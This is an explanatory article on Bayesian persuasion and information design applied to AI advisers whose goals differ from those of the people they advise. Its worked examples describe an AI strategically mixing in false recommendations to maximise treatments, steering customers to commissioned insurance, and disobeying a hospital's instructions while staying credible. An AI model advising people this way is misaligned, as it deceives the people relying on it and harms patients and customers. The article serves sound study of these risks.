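# How AI advisers recommend actions to people who cannot observe the state of the world

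## What is the problem when an AI adviser sees what the decision maker cannot?

An AI adviser is a system that has information about some fact and recommends an action to a person who must decide without seeing that fact. Examples include software that reads medical scans, a chatbot that has compared forty insurance policies for a customer, and a coding agent that tells an engineer a patch is safe to merge. Economists have studied this arrangement since the early 1980s, mostly with lobbyists, prosecutors and salespeople in mind. In the last few years, they and some computer scientists have applied the same models to AI.

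A problem arises only when the decision maker cannot observe the state of the world and the adviser's goal may differ from hers. She would not need an adviser if she could observe the state herself, and an adviser that shared her goal could name the best action for her to take. When both conditions hold, she has to use what she knows about the adviser to judge how far to trust its recommendation.

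### The doctor and the scan

For example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Of every 100 patients she sees with the same symptoms, 30 need treatment and 70 do not, but she cannot tell which. She gets 1 for treating a patient who needs it or not treating one who does not, and 0 for a wrong choice. An AI system reads a scan that shows without error whether the patient needs treatment. The AI's goal is for the doctor to treat the patient, whatever the scan shows.

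| | Patient needs treatment (30%) | Patient does not need it (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats | doctor 1, AI 1 | doctor 0, AI 1 |
| Doctor does not treat | doctor 0, AI 0 | doctor 1, AI 0 |

The numbers come from an example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor wants a judge to convict every defendant, 30% of whom are guilty.

Without advice, the doctor does best by never treating anyone. She is then right for 70 patients in 100, whereas treating everyone would make her right for only 30. If she could read the scan herself, she would be right every time, so the AI's information can raise her accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The practical question is how much of that improvement she gets when the AI pursues its own goal. Even an AI that cares only about treatment does better with full honesty than with no influence, because a doctor who ignores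 it treats nobody and one who learns the truth from it treats 30 patients in 100. It would do better still if she treated more than 30.

The theory can refer to an AI system's "goal" without making a claim about its inner life. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) allows two readings of a system's preferences. On the literal reading, the preferences are the system's rewards. On the looser reading, the system's choices are coherent enough that an observer can describe them as if it were maximising something. The looser reading is enough for the doctor example, where the AI could favour treatment because its vendor earns a fee per procedure, or because its training penalised missed illness but never needless treatment.

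### The parts of the model

The *state* is the fact that the decision maker cannot observe, here need or no need. Her *prior* is the probability she gives to each state before she hears anything, here 0.3 for need and 0.7 for no need. Each party has a *utility*, a number for every combination of action and state. The decision maker's utility is usually written u(a, ω) and the adviser's v(a, ω), where a is the action and ω is the state.

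A *signal* is anything whose chances depend on the state, so that hearing it teaches her something: a risk score, a paragraph of explanation, the single word "treat". Her *posterior* is her probability for each state once she has heard it. Her *best response* is the action with the highest expected utility under that posterior. If p is her posterior probability that the patient needs treatment, treating earns her p on average and not treating earns her 1 − p, so she treats when p is at least one half. (At exactly one half she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow settle such ties in the adviser's favour.)

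A real system would give the doctor more than one word, but its output affects payoffs only through whether she treats, so each output can be relabelled with the action it leads to. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, use this argument, a form of the revelation principle, to restrict attention to advisers that send only recommended actions. The relabelling takes more care when the doctor has evidence of her own, because the same risk score might then lead her to treat one patient and not another.

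The adviser's behaviour is then a *recommendation rule*, which gives the probability of recommending each action in each state. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this whole rule a "signal", while other papers use that word for what the adviser observes, which makes the literature harder to read.

In the most studied version of the model, events run in this order:

1. The adviser fixes a recommendation rule, and the decision maker learns what it is.
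2. Chance settles the state.
3. The adviser observes the state and makes the recommendation that the rule gives for it.
4. The decision maker updates her prior by Bayes' rule and acts.
5. Both parties receive their payoffs.

### What a recommendation reveals

Suppose the AI recommends treatment for all 30 patients who need it and also for 10 of the 70 who do not. The doctor knows this rule. When she hears "treat", she knows that her patient is one of 40, of whom 30 need treatment. Bayes' rule is no more than this count written with probabilities:

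P(need | "treat") = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/7) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

She treats when the AI says "treat". It says "do not treat" for 60 of every 100 patients, none of whom needs treatment, and she leaves them untreated. She makes the right decision for 90 of the 100. The AI gets 40 treatments, ten more than if it had told her exactly which patients needed treatment.

Now suppose the AI exaggerates more, recommending treatment for 50 of the 70 healthy patients as well as the 30 sick ones. Only 30 of the 80 patients it recommends treating need treatment, so the doctor's posterior after hearing "treat" is 0.375. She does not treat, and the AI gains nothing. If it had recommended treatment for everyone, the recommendation would have carried no information and her posterior would have stayed at 0.3. Some exaggeration therefore benefits the AI, but too much leads the doctor to disregard its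 advice. Kamenica and Gentzkow calculate how much exaggeration is best for the adviser; in their example, the judge convicts 60% of defendants.

The arithmetic also shows that the doctor has to know the AI's rule for making recommendations, even if she already knows that the scan is accurate. She hears the same word under all of these rules, so she cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether her posterior should be 0.75 or 0.375. The correct posterior depends on what the AI would have recommended for other patients.

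### Where models of advice differ

So far, we have assumed that the AI follows a rule the doctor knows. Economists call this *commitment*, and they call the model that combines it with a decision maker who updates by Bayes' rule *Bayesian persuasion*. In the courtroom version, the commitment comes from the law, which requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of whichever investigation they choose to run. Without commitment, the AI chooses what to say after reading the scan, and if the patient is healthy, it has no reason to stop at ten in seventy. Such costless, unverifiable advice is *cheap talk*. Bergemann and Morris stress that the timing matters, because an information designer settles the rule before the state is known, whereas a cheap-talk adviser chooses its message afterwards.

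The doctor above also knew the AI's objective. With a new or opaque system, she may only be able to guess it. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) assume that the decision maker knows the probability that the adviser reports truthfully. They assume nothing about what it does otherwise, so she plans for the worst case. Bergemann, Koh and Morris instead assume that the designer of an AI system has a probability distribution over the system's bias, which is the distance between the action that best meets its objective and the action that is best.

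The decision maker may also have her own evidence, such as an examination or a blood test, and this usually limits the adviser's influence. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) gives the example of a bank regulator who wants a depositor not to withdraw his money. The depositor privately receives a hint about the bank's health. As the hint's accuracy approaches certainty, he comes to act as he would with full information, whatever the regulator tells him.

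It also matters whether anyone later learns what the state was, because they can then grade the adviser. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a paper on AI systems that report their own confidence, distinguishes its setting from cheap talk on the grounds that scoring a report against outcomes makes the report directly affect the adviser's payoff. In medicine, learning the state is harder than it looks. An untreated patient who gets worse shows that the advice was bad, but a treated patient who recovers may have needed the treatment or may have been healthy all along. An adviser that favours treatment makes its mistakes among treated patients, where they are hard to detect.

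### Where the models come from

The theory started with two papers. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the first general treatment of advice without commitment. In this model, a better-informed sender sends a possibly noisy message to a receiver, whose action then determines the welfare of both. The sender reports only the range in which its observation falls, and under some further assumptions, communication is more informative the closer the two parties' preferences are. *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (Myerson, 1982) studied a mediator who cannot control people's actions but can collect their private information and send them recommendations.

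Bayesian persuasion came almost thirty years later. Kamenica and Gentzkow gave the sender the ability to commit, using formal methods very similar to those Aumann and Maschler had developed for repeated games. In contrast to Crawford and Sobel's result, they found that bringing the two parties' preferences closer together can reduce how much a sender with commitment communicates. Whether a better-aligned adviser tells you more therefore depends on the model.

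Bergemann and Morris then treated Myerson's problem and Kamenica and Gentzkow's as special cases of one general problem. Myerson's has many players and a mediator who knows nothing they do not, while Kamenica and Gentzkow's has one player and a better-informed adviser. *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) covers the case with many players and a better-informed adviser. It describes every outcome that could arise if the players saw some extra information beyond what they already had, and shows that this set shrinks as the players' own information improves. Their 2019 survey adds that the "designer" can be a metaphor. This is useful for AI because an analyst can ask what any recommendation rule could lead a doctor to do without assuming that a person or system chose the rule.

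The direct applications to AI alignment are recent. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) model an AI that observes a string of bits that a person must guess. She scores a point for each bit she gets right, and the AI scores a point for each bit she guesses to be 1. With a single bit that has a 30% chance of being 1, this is the same as the doctor's problem. They argue for using theory on the grounds that experiments on misleading models, though important, do not by themselves yield general guarantees about what a strategic holder of information will reveal. That seems right, but their guarantees assume that the person knows the AI's signalling scheme, and few users of a commercial chatbot do. Dworczak and Smolin drop that assumption for the misaligned adviser and get more cautious decision rules as a result.

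### Two meanings of "obedience"

One word in this literature causes more confusion than the rest. In the theory of advice, obedience is a condition on what the *person* finds it best to do. A recommendation rule satisfies the *obedience constraint* if, given the recommendation and the rule behind it, following the recommendation is at least as good for the decision maker as any other action. In symbols, for every recommended action a and every alternative a′:

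Σ_ω P(ω) × P(recommend a | ω) × [u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)] ≥ 0,

where P(ω) is the prior and the sum runs over the states. For the doctor who hears "treat", the rule with ten needless recommendations gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which passes. The greedier rule gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which fails. Since she has only two actions, this amounts to asking whether her posterior for need is at least one half, and Yachbes and Tardos state the condition in that form for each bit. Nobody orders the doctor to do anything, and the AI cannot pay her. She "obeys" because the advice is informative enough to act on.

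In work on AI agents, the same word, "obedience", describes the machine. Bergemann, Koh and Morris consider a system that takes actions itself. They call a mechanism incentive compatible when the system's best choice is to report its type (its preferences, abilities and information) honestly and then take the action the designer prescribes. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) likewise uses "obedience" for the condition that a prescribed action is the agent's best choice. *Agent obedience* is a clearer name for this. Unlike an adviser, the designer can also change the system's rewards or prohibit some of its actions.

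Both uses come from Myerson's mediator. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) describes a plan in which everyone reports private information to the mediator and receives a recommended action. The plan has to give people a reason to report honestly and a reason to be "obedient", which means doing as the mediator recommends. The obedience condition applies to whoever takes the action, which is the doctor when a doctor acts on an AI's advice and the AI when a hospital lets it order treatments itself.

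An AI can satisfy the obedience constraint and still disobey its instructions. Suppose the hospital has told its AI to recommend treatment only for patients who need it, but in every hundred patients the AI also recommends treatment for ten who don't. The doctor is right to follow every recommendation she hears, so the obedience constraint holds even though the AI has disobeyed the hospital.

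## How does an adviser with its own goal choose what to recommend?

If 30 of 100 patients are sick, an AI whose goal is to have every patient treated does best by recommending treatment for those 30 and for 30 healthy patients. The doctor then follows every recommendation and is right for 70 patients, the same number as without the AI. This result assumes that the AI must follow a rule the doctor knows and that she has no evidence of her own.

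### Replacing messages with recommended actions

Treating the AI's messages as recommended actions makes it manageable to find the AI's best rule, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the adviser does just as well with recommendations alone. Their proof combines all the messages that would lead the decision maker to choose the same action into one recommendation.

Suppose the AI reports one of three risk levels. It labels 20 patients in 100 "high risk", and all of them need treatment. It labels another 20 "moderate", of whom 10 need treatment, and the remaining 60 "low", of whom none do. The doctor treats the 40 patients in the first two groups. If the AI instead recommends "treat" for those 40, she believes each has a 30/40 = 0.75 chance of needing treatment. She treats the same people, so neither her payoff nor the AI's changes. If treating is at least as good as not treating within each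 group, it is also at least as good for the two groups together.

The doctor can no longer tell which cases are certain and which are 50-50. This makes her no worse off in this decision, but it would matter if she had only 20 beds.

The argument also assumes that she averages correctly. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) notes that the replacement can fail for people who update their beliefs with a bias, although it still works for the particular bias studied there. Free text is also difficult because readers can interpret a message, such as a reference letter, in several ways. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) therefore lets one message lead to a range of actions with different probabilities. The simplification is safe for a rational doctor, but applying it to chatbot users is a modelling choice.

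### The adviser's problem as a linear program

Let q(ω, a) be the probability that the state is ω and the adviser recommends a. This is the prior P(ω) multiplied by the chance of recommending a in that state. The adviser chooses these numbers to maximise its own expected utility,

Σ_ω Σ_a q(ω, a) × v(a, ω),

subject to three conditions:

1. q(ω, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.
2. Σ_a q(ω, a) = P(ω) for every state ω.
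3. Σ_ω q(ω, a) × [u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)] ≥ 0 for every recommended action a and every alternative a′.

The first two constraints make q a set of probabilities that agrees with the prior, because an adviser can choose what to say about sick patients but not how many there are. The third is the obedience constraint. Bayes' rule would divide its sum by the total probability of recommending a, but dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sum's sign, so Bergemann and Morris leave out the division to keep the constraint linear in the probabilities. The objective is linear too, so standard software can solve the whole problem. Dughmi (2017) writes out the same program in *Algorithmic Information Structure Design*, using the probability of each recommendation given the state.

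The adviser's utility v appears only in the objective, so the set of rules that the decision maker would obey does not depend on what the adviser wants. An analyst can therefore work out everything that advice could lead her to do without knowing the adviser's goal.

The program is harder to solve for large problems because it needs a variable for every pair of state and action. Dughmi reports results with Haifeng Xu on an adviser recommending one of many options whose payoffs are independent. If all the options follow the same distribution, a fast algorithm finds the best rule. If their distributions differ, no fast algorithm can compute the adviser's best payoff exactly, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. A perfectly optimising adviser is therefore an idealisation when there are many options with different distributions.

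### Solving the doctor's case

With two states and two actions, the program is small enough to solve by hand. Let y be the share of all patients who are sick and receive a recommendation for treatment, and let x be the share who are healthy and receive one. The AI's payoff is y + x. Since 30% of patients are sick and 70% are healthy, y ≤ 0.3 and x ≤ 0.7.

If the doctor follows "treat", she is right in a share y of all cases and wrong in a share x, and if she ignores it, she is right in x and wrong in y. She will therefore follow it only if y ≥ x. She will follow "do not treat" only if 0.7 − x ≥ 0.3 − y, which is true whenever y ≥ x.

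Raising y increases the number of treatments and also loosens the constraint, so the AI recommends treatment for every sick patient, which gives y = 0.3. It then raises x to 0.3, the highest value the constraint allows. At that value, the AI recommends treatment for 30 of every 70 healthy patients, so a healthy patient receives the recommendation with probability 3/7.

| AI's recommendation | Patients who need treatment | Patients who do not | Total |
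|---|---|---|---|
| "Treat" | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| "Do not treat" | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The AI could choose the 30 healthy patients whose scans look most alarming to a layperson, rather than 30 at random, as long as the doctor cannot tell them from the sick patients.

The doctor is right about 30 sick patients and 40 healthy ones, or 70 in all. She now mistakenly treats 30 healthy patients, whereas without the AI she would have left 30 sick ones untreated. Both errors lower her utility equally, so she is no better off.

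Under any rule she obeys, her accuracy is y + (0.7 − x), or 0.7 + (y − x). The difference y − x is the slack in the obedience constraint, which is how much better she does by following "treat" than by ignoring it. Her gain from advice is exactly this slack. Adding ten healthy patients left a slack of 0.2, so she was right for 90 patients in 100. The AI's best rule leaves no slack, so its advice does not improve her accuracy.

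Suppose a stricter doctor thinks a needless treatment is three times as bad as a missed one. She then treats only if her posterior probability that a patient is sick is at least three quarters, so the AI can recommend treatment for only ten healthy patients along with the thirty sick ones. She is right for 90 patients in 100, and a hospital that measured accuracy would credit the AI with a 20-point improvement. By her own standard she still gains nothing, because ten needless treatments at triple weight are as bad as the thirty missed ones they replaced.

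Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of this solution hold generally, apart from some special cases. The decision maker is certain she is right when she takes the action the adviser likes least, and she is indifferent between her action and some alternative when she takes one the adviser prefers. They apply this to a firm that decides how much customers can learn about a product before buying. The firm does best to make some customers certain that the product is not for them and leave the rest just willing to buy, which lets it capture the customers' entire benefit. A car salesman who tells some buyers not to buy gains credibility with the others. An adviser's honesty when it recommends against its own interest is therefore poor evidence about its other recommendations. For example, the AI is always right when it recommends "do not treat" but right half the time when it recommends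 "treat".

The figure of 60 treatments depends on the doctor treating when she is indifferent. If she needed slightly more than an even chance that a patient was sick, the AI could recommend treatment for 29 healthy patients instead of 30 and lose only one treatment.

### Can following the advice make her worse off?

A rational doctor cannot do worse on average with an adviser than without one. The standard reason, given in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026), is that she can always ignore the adviser and act as she would have anyway. This guarantee depends on her having the right prior.

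Suppose 30 patients in 100 are sick but the doctor believes that 40 are, and the AI knows about her mistake. It can recommend treatment for all the sick patients and two thirds of the healthy ones. By her count, "treat" then covers 40 sick patients and 40 healthy ones, so she follows it. In fact it covers 30 sick patients and about 47 healthy ones. She makes the right choice for about 53 patients, compared with 70 if she had ignored the AI and treated no one.

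The opposite mistake helps her. If she believes only 20 patients in 100 are sick, the AI can include no more than a quarter of the healthy patients, and she is right for 82.5 in 100 on average. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) finds the same pattern in a model where the state has two parts and a naive receiver misjudges how they are related. He tends to lose if he overestimates how often he and the sender want the same action, and to gain if he underestimates it. The doctor and the AI want the same action when the patient is sick.

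### The same answer as a picture

Kamenica and Gentzkow also solve the problem with a graph. In this example, it plots the AI's payoff against the doctor's posterior p. The payoff steps up from 0 to 1 when p reaches one half, because the doctor does not treat below that point.

Any recommendation rule splits the prior into posteriors that average to the prior. Adding ten healthy patients gives the doctor a posterior of 0.75 for 40% of patients and 0 for the other 60%, and 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that every set of posteriors that averages to the prior comes from some rule.

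The AI's payoff from a split into two posteriors is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between the corresponding points on the graph. For the rule that adds ten patients, the line runs from (0, 0) to (0.75, 1), and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.4. The AI wants the highest possible line, which runs from (0, 0) to the top edge of the step at (0.5, 1) and has a height of 0.6 at the prior.

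Doing this for every possible prior traces out the *concave envelope*, the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph (Kamenica and Gentzkow call it the concave closure). Here it rises as 2p up to one half and then stays flat at 1. Its height at the prior is the most the AI can get, and the ends of the sloping line, at 0 and 0.5, are the posteriors the rule should produce. Out of every 100 patients, the doctor should have a posterior of 0 for 40 and 0.5 for the other 60. Half of those 60 are healthy, which makes 30 of the 70 healthy patients, or 3/7 again. At priors of one half or more, the envelope coincides with the step, and the AI gains nothing from giving advice because the doctor already treats everyone.

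Drawing the doctor's payoff on the same graph shows why she gains nothing. With posterior p, she is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, so her payoff forms a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5. The AI's recommendations give her posteriors of 0 and 0.5. Both lie on the left arm of the V, which is a straight line, so her average payoff stays at 0.7. She gains only if some recommendation raises her posterior above 0.5, where she strictly prefers to treat.

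### When the decision maker gains

If the AI had the same utility as the doctor, its payoff graph would be that same V. The highest line would join the two tips, where she is certain of the state, so the AI would report every scan truthfully. If its goal were for her to be wrong as often as possible, its graph would be an upside-down V. That graph is already concave, so the AI would do best to reveal nothing. Dughmi gives these as the two extreme cases.

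Partly shared goals can help the doctor a great deal or not at all. Suppose the AI still earns 1 for each treatment but loses c for each needless one, so its payoff becomes y + (1 − c)x. For any c below 1, the payoff still rises with x, so the AI adds the same thirty healthy patients and the doctor gains nothing. Once c exceeds 1, it adds none and she is right every time. A developer who raised c from 0 to 0.9 would therefore greatly increase the penalty for needless treatment without changing a single recommendation. This happens because a linear program has a solution at a corner of the set of allowed rules, and a modest change in the objective often leaves the same corner best.

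Kamenica and Gentzkow find a similar jump when the action is a point on a scale. In their example, a politician wants to set a policy equal to the socially best level ω, and a lobbyist wants αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω\* is a fixed and extreme target. The weight α measures how far the lobbyist's wishes follow the facts. The politician sets the policy at her expected value of ω, and the only part of the lobbyist's payoff that disclosure can affect is the average of

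(2α − 1) × (her expected value of ω)².

More information spreads out her expectations, which raises the average of their squares. The lobbyist therefore reveals everything if α is above one half and nothing if it is below. The target ω\* does not affect what he discloses, because information cannot shift her average expectation towards it. This suggests asking whether an AI adviser's preferred action changes with the facts, as well as how extreme that action is.

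An adviser whose goals are closer to those of the person it advises may reveal less, because it may need less information to change her decision. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) works out when this happens. One way to align the adviser's goals with the person's is to add a bonus that depends on her payoff. If the bonus grows at a steady or increasing rate as her payoff rises, the adviser provides more information under the paper's conditions. If the bonus levels off, the adviser may provide less.

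The decision maker may also gain a little when she has many options. Dughmi describes an academic who has many students and recommends one to a company. Each student is equally likely to be worth 0, slightly more than 1, or 2 to the company, and the academic benefits only if the company hires a student of the middle value. He recommends such a student whenever he has one. The company does best to accept, because that student is worth slightly more than a random pick would be on average.

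The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that compares forty insurance policies and earns commission only on the middling ones. Suppose a middling policy is worth 1.1 to the customer. She would expect about 1.03 if she chose at random, 1.1 if she followed this chatbot, and almost certainly 2 if she followed an honest one. She therefore gets about 7% of the improvement over a random choice that the chatbot's information could have given her, while the chatbot almost always gets its commission.

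### Many linked decisions

An adviser often advises on several related questions at once. For example, an engineer might have to accept or reject six patches that a coding agent has examined, when the agent's goal is for her to accept as many as possible. In a June 2026 preprint, Yachbes and Tardos ask how much the engineer can gain.

In their bit-guessing model, the state is a string of n bits, and here bit i is 1 if patch i is sound. The person scores a point for each correct guess and the AI for each guess of 1. Write p_i for the prior probability that bit i is 1. Without advice she guesses the likelier value of each bit, so her expected score is

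R₀ = Σ_i max(p_i, 1 − p_i).

The AI may have several rules that are equally good for it. Yachbes and Tardos take the one among them that is best for the person and call her score under it R_max. They prove that for every prior,

R_max ≤ (n + R₀)/2.

Without advice, the person expects to make n − R₀ mistakes, and the AI's advice can remove at most half of them. She can expect to get at least half the bits right by guessing, so R₀ ≥ n/2, and this limit gives R_max/R₀ ≤ 3/2.

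The proof starts from a trade-off between the person's score and the AI's. For each bit, the person gets a point if the guess is correct, and the AI gets a point if the guess is 1. Their points add up to at most 1 if the true bit is 0 and at most 2 if it is 1. Over the whole string, their expected scores therefore add up to at most n + P, where n is the string's length and P is the expected number of 1s. If the AI can guarantee itself a certain expected score, the person's expected score is at most n + P minus that amount.

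Next, Yachbes and Tardos construct a rule that guarantees the AI a good score. The AI looks at the true string X, draws a second string Y independently from the prior, and shows the person both without saying which is which. By symmetry each is equally likely to be the true one. Wherever at least one of the strings has a 1, her posterior for that bit is one half or 1, and she guesses 1. Wherever both have a 0, she guesses 0. She therefore guesses 1 for bit i with probability

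1 − (1 − p_i)² = 2p_i − p_i².

The AI must do at least this well under its best rule. Subtracting this from the trade-off leaves the person at most 1 + p_i − (2p_i − p_i²) = 1 − p_i + p_i² per bit. If p_i is below one half, she would have scored 1 − p_i without advice, so her gain on that bit is at most p_i². This is no more than p_i/2, half her chance of a mistake without advice. The case above one half works the same way, and adding up the bits gives the bound.

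The pairing rule is a tool for the proof and is usually not the AI's best choice. In the doctor's case, with one bit and p = 0.3, the pairing rule would lead her to treat 51 patients in 100, fewer than the 60 the AI can achieve.

If the bits are independent, the person gains nothing. The AI can apply the solution from the doctor example to each bit separately. It recommends 1 whenever the bit is 1. When the bit is 0, it recommends 1 with probability p_i/(1 − p_i), or always if p_i is at least one half. This gives the AI the highest score it can get on every bit while she still follows its recommendations, and by the trade-off, she then gets exactly R₀. An engineer reviewing unrelated patches is in the doctor's position with each patch.

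Her gain is also limited when the bits are nearly independent. If every string has at least 1 − η times the probability it would have under independent bits with the same individual probabilities, she gains at most ηn points. For six patches and η = 0.1, that is 0.6 of a patch.

Correlation can help her because one message has to serve for all the bits. A recommendation that brings one bit to exactly one half also changes her beliefs about the others, and the AI may be unable to leave her indifferent about all of them at once. Yachbes and Tardos give a six-bit example in which only six strings are possible:

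| String | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| 010111 | 0.3 |
| 001000 | 0.2 |
| 111000 | 0.2 |
| 100110 | 0.1 |
| 100011 | 0.1 |
| 100101 | 0.1 |

Five of the bits have an even chance of being 1 and the third has a chance of 0.4, so without advice the person expects to get 3.1 bits right. Under the constructed rule, each recommendation narrows the possibilities to two equally likely strings. For example, when the AI recommends "100111", she can infer that the true string is either 100101 or 100110. Her expected score rises to 3.9 while the AI's is 5, and a separate calculation confirms that no obedient rule gives the AI more than 5. The ratio of her score with advice to her score without it is 39/31, or about 1.258, which rules out a general bound of 5/4.

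This gain depends on how the AI breaks a tie. If it said nothing, the person would be indifferent about five bits, and under the model's convention she could guess 1 for each of them. The AI would again score 5, while she would stay at 3.1. Silence and the rule that helps her therefore give the AI the same score, and the figure of 39/31 appears only because R_max uses the helpful rule. The bound is an upper limit on her benefit, which could be zero.

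The number 3/2 also applies only to one narrow family of payoffs. A person guessing bits is right at least half the time without help, so even an honest adviser could at most double her score. The theorem does not cover someone choosing among ten equally likely options, who could do ten times better with honest advice. It also does not cover an adviser that sees only part of the state, or a person for whom one wrong bit spoils the rest, as a single bad patch might break a build.

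Even within the model, the best possible constant is unknown. It lies between 39/31 and 3/2, and no prior reaches 3/2 exactly. Reaching 3/2 would require every bit to have an even chance of being 1, but then the AI could get the maximum score by staying silent, and the trade-off would leave the person with no gain.

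## What changes when the decision maker knows something too?

How much a decision maker's own evidence limits an adviser depends on whether the adviser can see that evidence. Suppose the doctor now examines each patient before she hears from the AI. Her finding is positive or negative and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient needs treatment. The AI has this accuracy figure, and its objective is still to get as many patients treated as possible.

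| Doctor's finding | Patients who need treatment | Patients who do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Negative | 6 | 56 | 62 |

On her own, she treats the 38 patients with a positive finding, because most of them need treatment, and leaves the other 62 untreated. She is right for 24 of the 38 and 56 of the 62, or 80 patients in total.

The AI's previously best rule now works badly for it. Under that rule, it recommends treatment for the 30 sick patients and for 30 healthy ones. Among the patients who get this recommendation after a negative finding, 6 are sick and 24 are healthy, so the doctor ignores the recommendation for them. She treats only 30 patients, fewer than she would have without the AI, and makes the right decision for 88 patients overall.

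### One constraint for each finding

The obedience constraint has to hold separately for each piece of evidence she might have. Economists call this evidence her *type*, written t. For every type t, recommended action a and alternative a′, the constraint is

Σ_ω P(ω) × P(t | ω) × P(recommend a | t, ω) × [u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)] ≥ 0.

The factor P(t | ω) is the probability of her evidence t in each state ω, and the recommendation can now depend on both her evidence and the state. Bergemann and Morris call any rule that meets all these constraints a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. When several people are involved, the rule recommends an action to each, and each must find it best to follow their recommendation when the others follow theirs.

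Bayes correlated equilibrium extends the correlated equilibrium that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, in which a mediator coordinates players who face no uncertainty about the state. In the extended version, the recommendations can also depend on facts that no player knows, such as a scan result that only the AI has read.

### If the AI sees the finding

An AI that sees the doctor's finding can advise on the positive and negative groups separately. The doctor already treats all 38 patients with a positive finding, so the AI recommends treatment for all of them. Among the 62 with a negative finding, it recommends treatment for the 6 who are sick and for 6 who are healthy, which leaves her just willing to follow. She therefore treats 38 + 12 = 50 patients. Her decision is right for 24 patients in the positive group and 6 + 50 = 56 in the negative group, or 80 in all, the same as without the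 AI.

No rule that meets the constraints produces more than 50 treatments per 100 patients. If a hospital's doctors have findings that are 80% accurate and treat 55 patients in 100, no extra information from any source can explain that rate. Either the doctors' payoffs differ from those in the model, or the doctors are not updating by Bayes' rule.

Bergemann and Morris call an adviser that sees the decision maker's evidence *omniscient*. They think this is sometimes the most natural case, since a bank regulator can read the same newspapers as the depositors. An AI that reads the whole patient record, including the doctor's notes, is in a similar position.

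### If the AI neither sees the finding nor asks for it

Now suppose the doctor keeps her finding to herself. The AI has to send the same message whatever she found, but she can respond to it differently depending on her finding. In this example, there are 300 patients, of whom 90 need treatment.

| AI's message | Patients who need treatment | Patients who do not | Patients the doctor treats |
|---|---|---|---|
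| "Treat whatever you found" | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| "Treat only if your finding is positive" | 50 | 200 | 80 |

If the doctor hears "treat whatever you found" after a negative finding, her patient is one of 16, of whom 8 are sick. If she hears "treat only if your finding is positive" after a positive finding, her patient is one of 80, of whom 40 are sick. In both cases the patient is as likely to be sick as healthy, so she is only just willing to treat. She treats 50 patients on the first recommendation and 80 on the second, which is 130 of the 300, or about 43%. She is right about the 80 sick patients she treats and the 160 healthy patients she doesn't, which is 240 of the 300, or 80% again.

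The graph method confirms that the AI cannot do better. Let x be the probability of need after the AI's message but before she takes her finding into account. With a negative finding, she treats if 0.2x ≥ 0.8(1 − x), so x must be at least 0.8. With a positive finding, she treats if 0.8x ≥ 0.2(1 − x), so x must be at least 0.2. The AI's payoff is therefore 0 below 0.2, then the chance of a positive finding, 0.2 + 0.6x, up to 0.8, and 1 from there on. The concave envelope has corners at (0, 0), (0.2, 0.32) and (0.8, 1). At the prior of 0.3 its height is

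0.32 + (0.1/0.6) × 0.68 = 13/30.

When the finding is private, the AI gets about 7 fewer treatments per 100 patients, but the doctor gains nothing. She can gain a lot from privacy when the finding is less accurate. The table gives the results per 100 patients for three levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy of finding | Right without the AI | AI sees the finding | AI does not see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 60 treated, 70 right | 50 treated, 80 right |
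| 75% | 75 | 55 treated, 75 right | about 44 treated, 75 right |
| 80% | 80 | 50 treated, 80 right | about 43 treated, 80 right |

A finding that is right 60% of the time does not help the doctor on its own, because most patients with a positive finding are still healthy. If the AI also sees the finding, it makes no difference that the doctor has it. Bergemann and Morris find something similar in an example about a firm deciding whether to invest: evidence too weak to change a decision does not limit an adviser who also sees it.

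If the AI does not see the doctor's weak finding, its best strategy is to make "treat" convincing even when that finding is negative. It recommends treatment for the 30 sick patients and only 20 healthy ones. Of these 50 patients, 24 have a negative finding and 12 of those are sick, so the doctor is just willing to treat them. The other 26 have a positive finding and 18 of them are sick, so following the recommendation for this group makes her strictly better off and accounts for her ten extra correct decisions.

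A doctor whose own finding is 75% accurate makes fewer correct decisions than one whose finding is 60% accurate. The AI no longer has to convince her every time, because it can leave many patients to her own finding and rely on her to treat the positive ones. So her protection comes from the AI having to persuade her without knowing what she has seen. A hospital that feeds doctors' notes into an AI with its own goal may remove that protection. If the AI shared the doctor's goal and its scan were imperfect, giving it the notes would help her.

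### If the AI asks

The AI could also ask the doctor what she found and tailor its recommendation to her answer, but she might lie. Under the rule for an AI that sees the finding, a doctor who reports a positive finding always hears "treat", so she learns nothing from it. One who reports a negative finding hears "treat" for every sick patient and for only 6 of every 56 healthy ones, which is much more useful. If she reported her 38 positive findings as negative, she would hear "treat" for all 24 sick patients and, on average, for 1.5 of the 14 healthy ones. By following those recommendations, she would be right for an average of 36.5 of the 38 patients, compared with 24 if she reported honestly.

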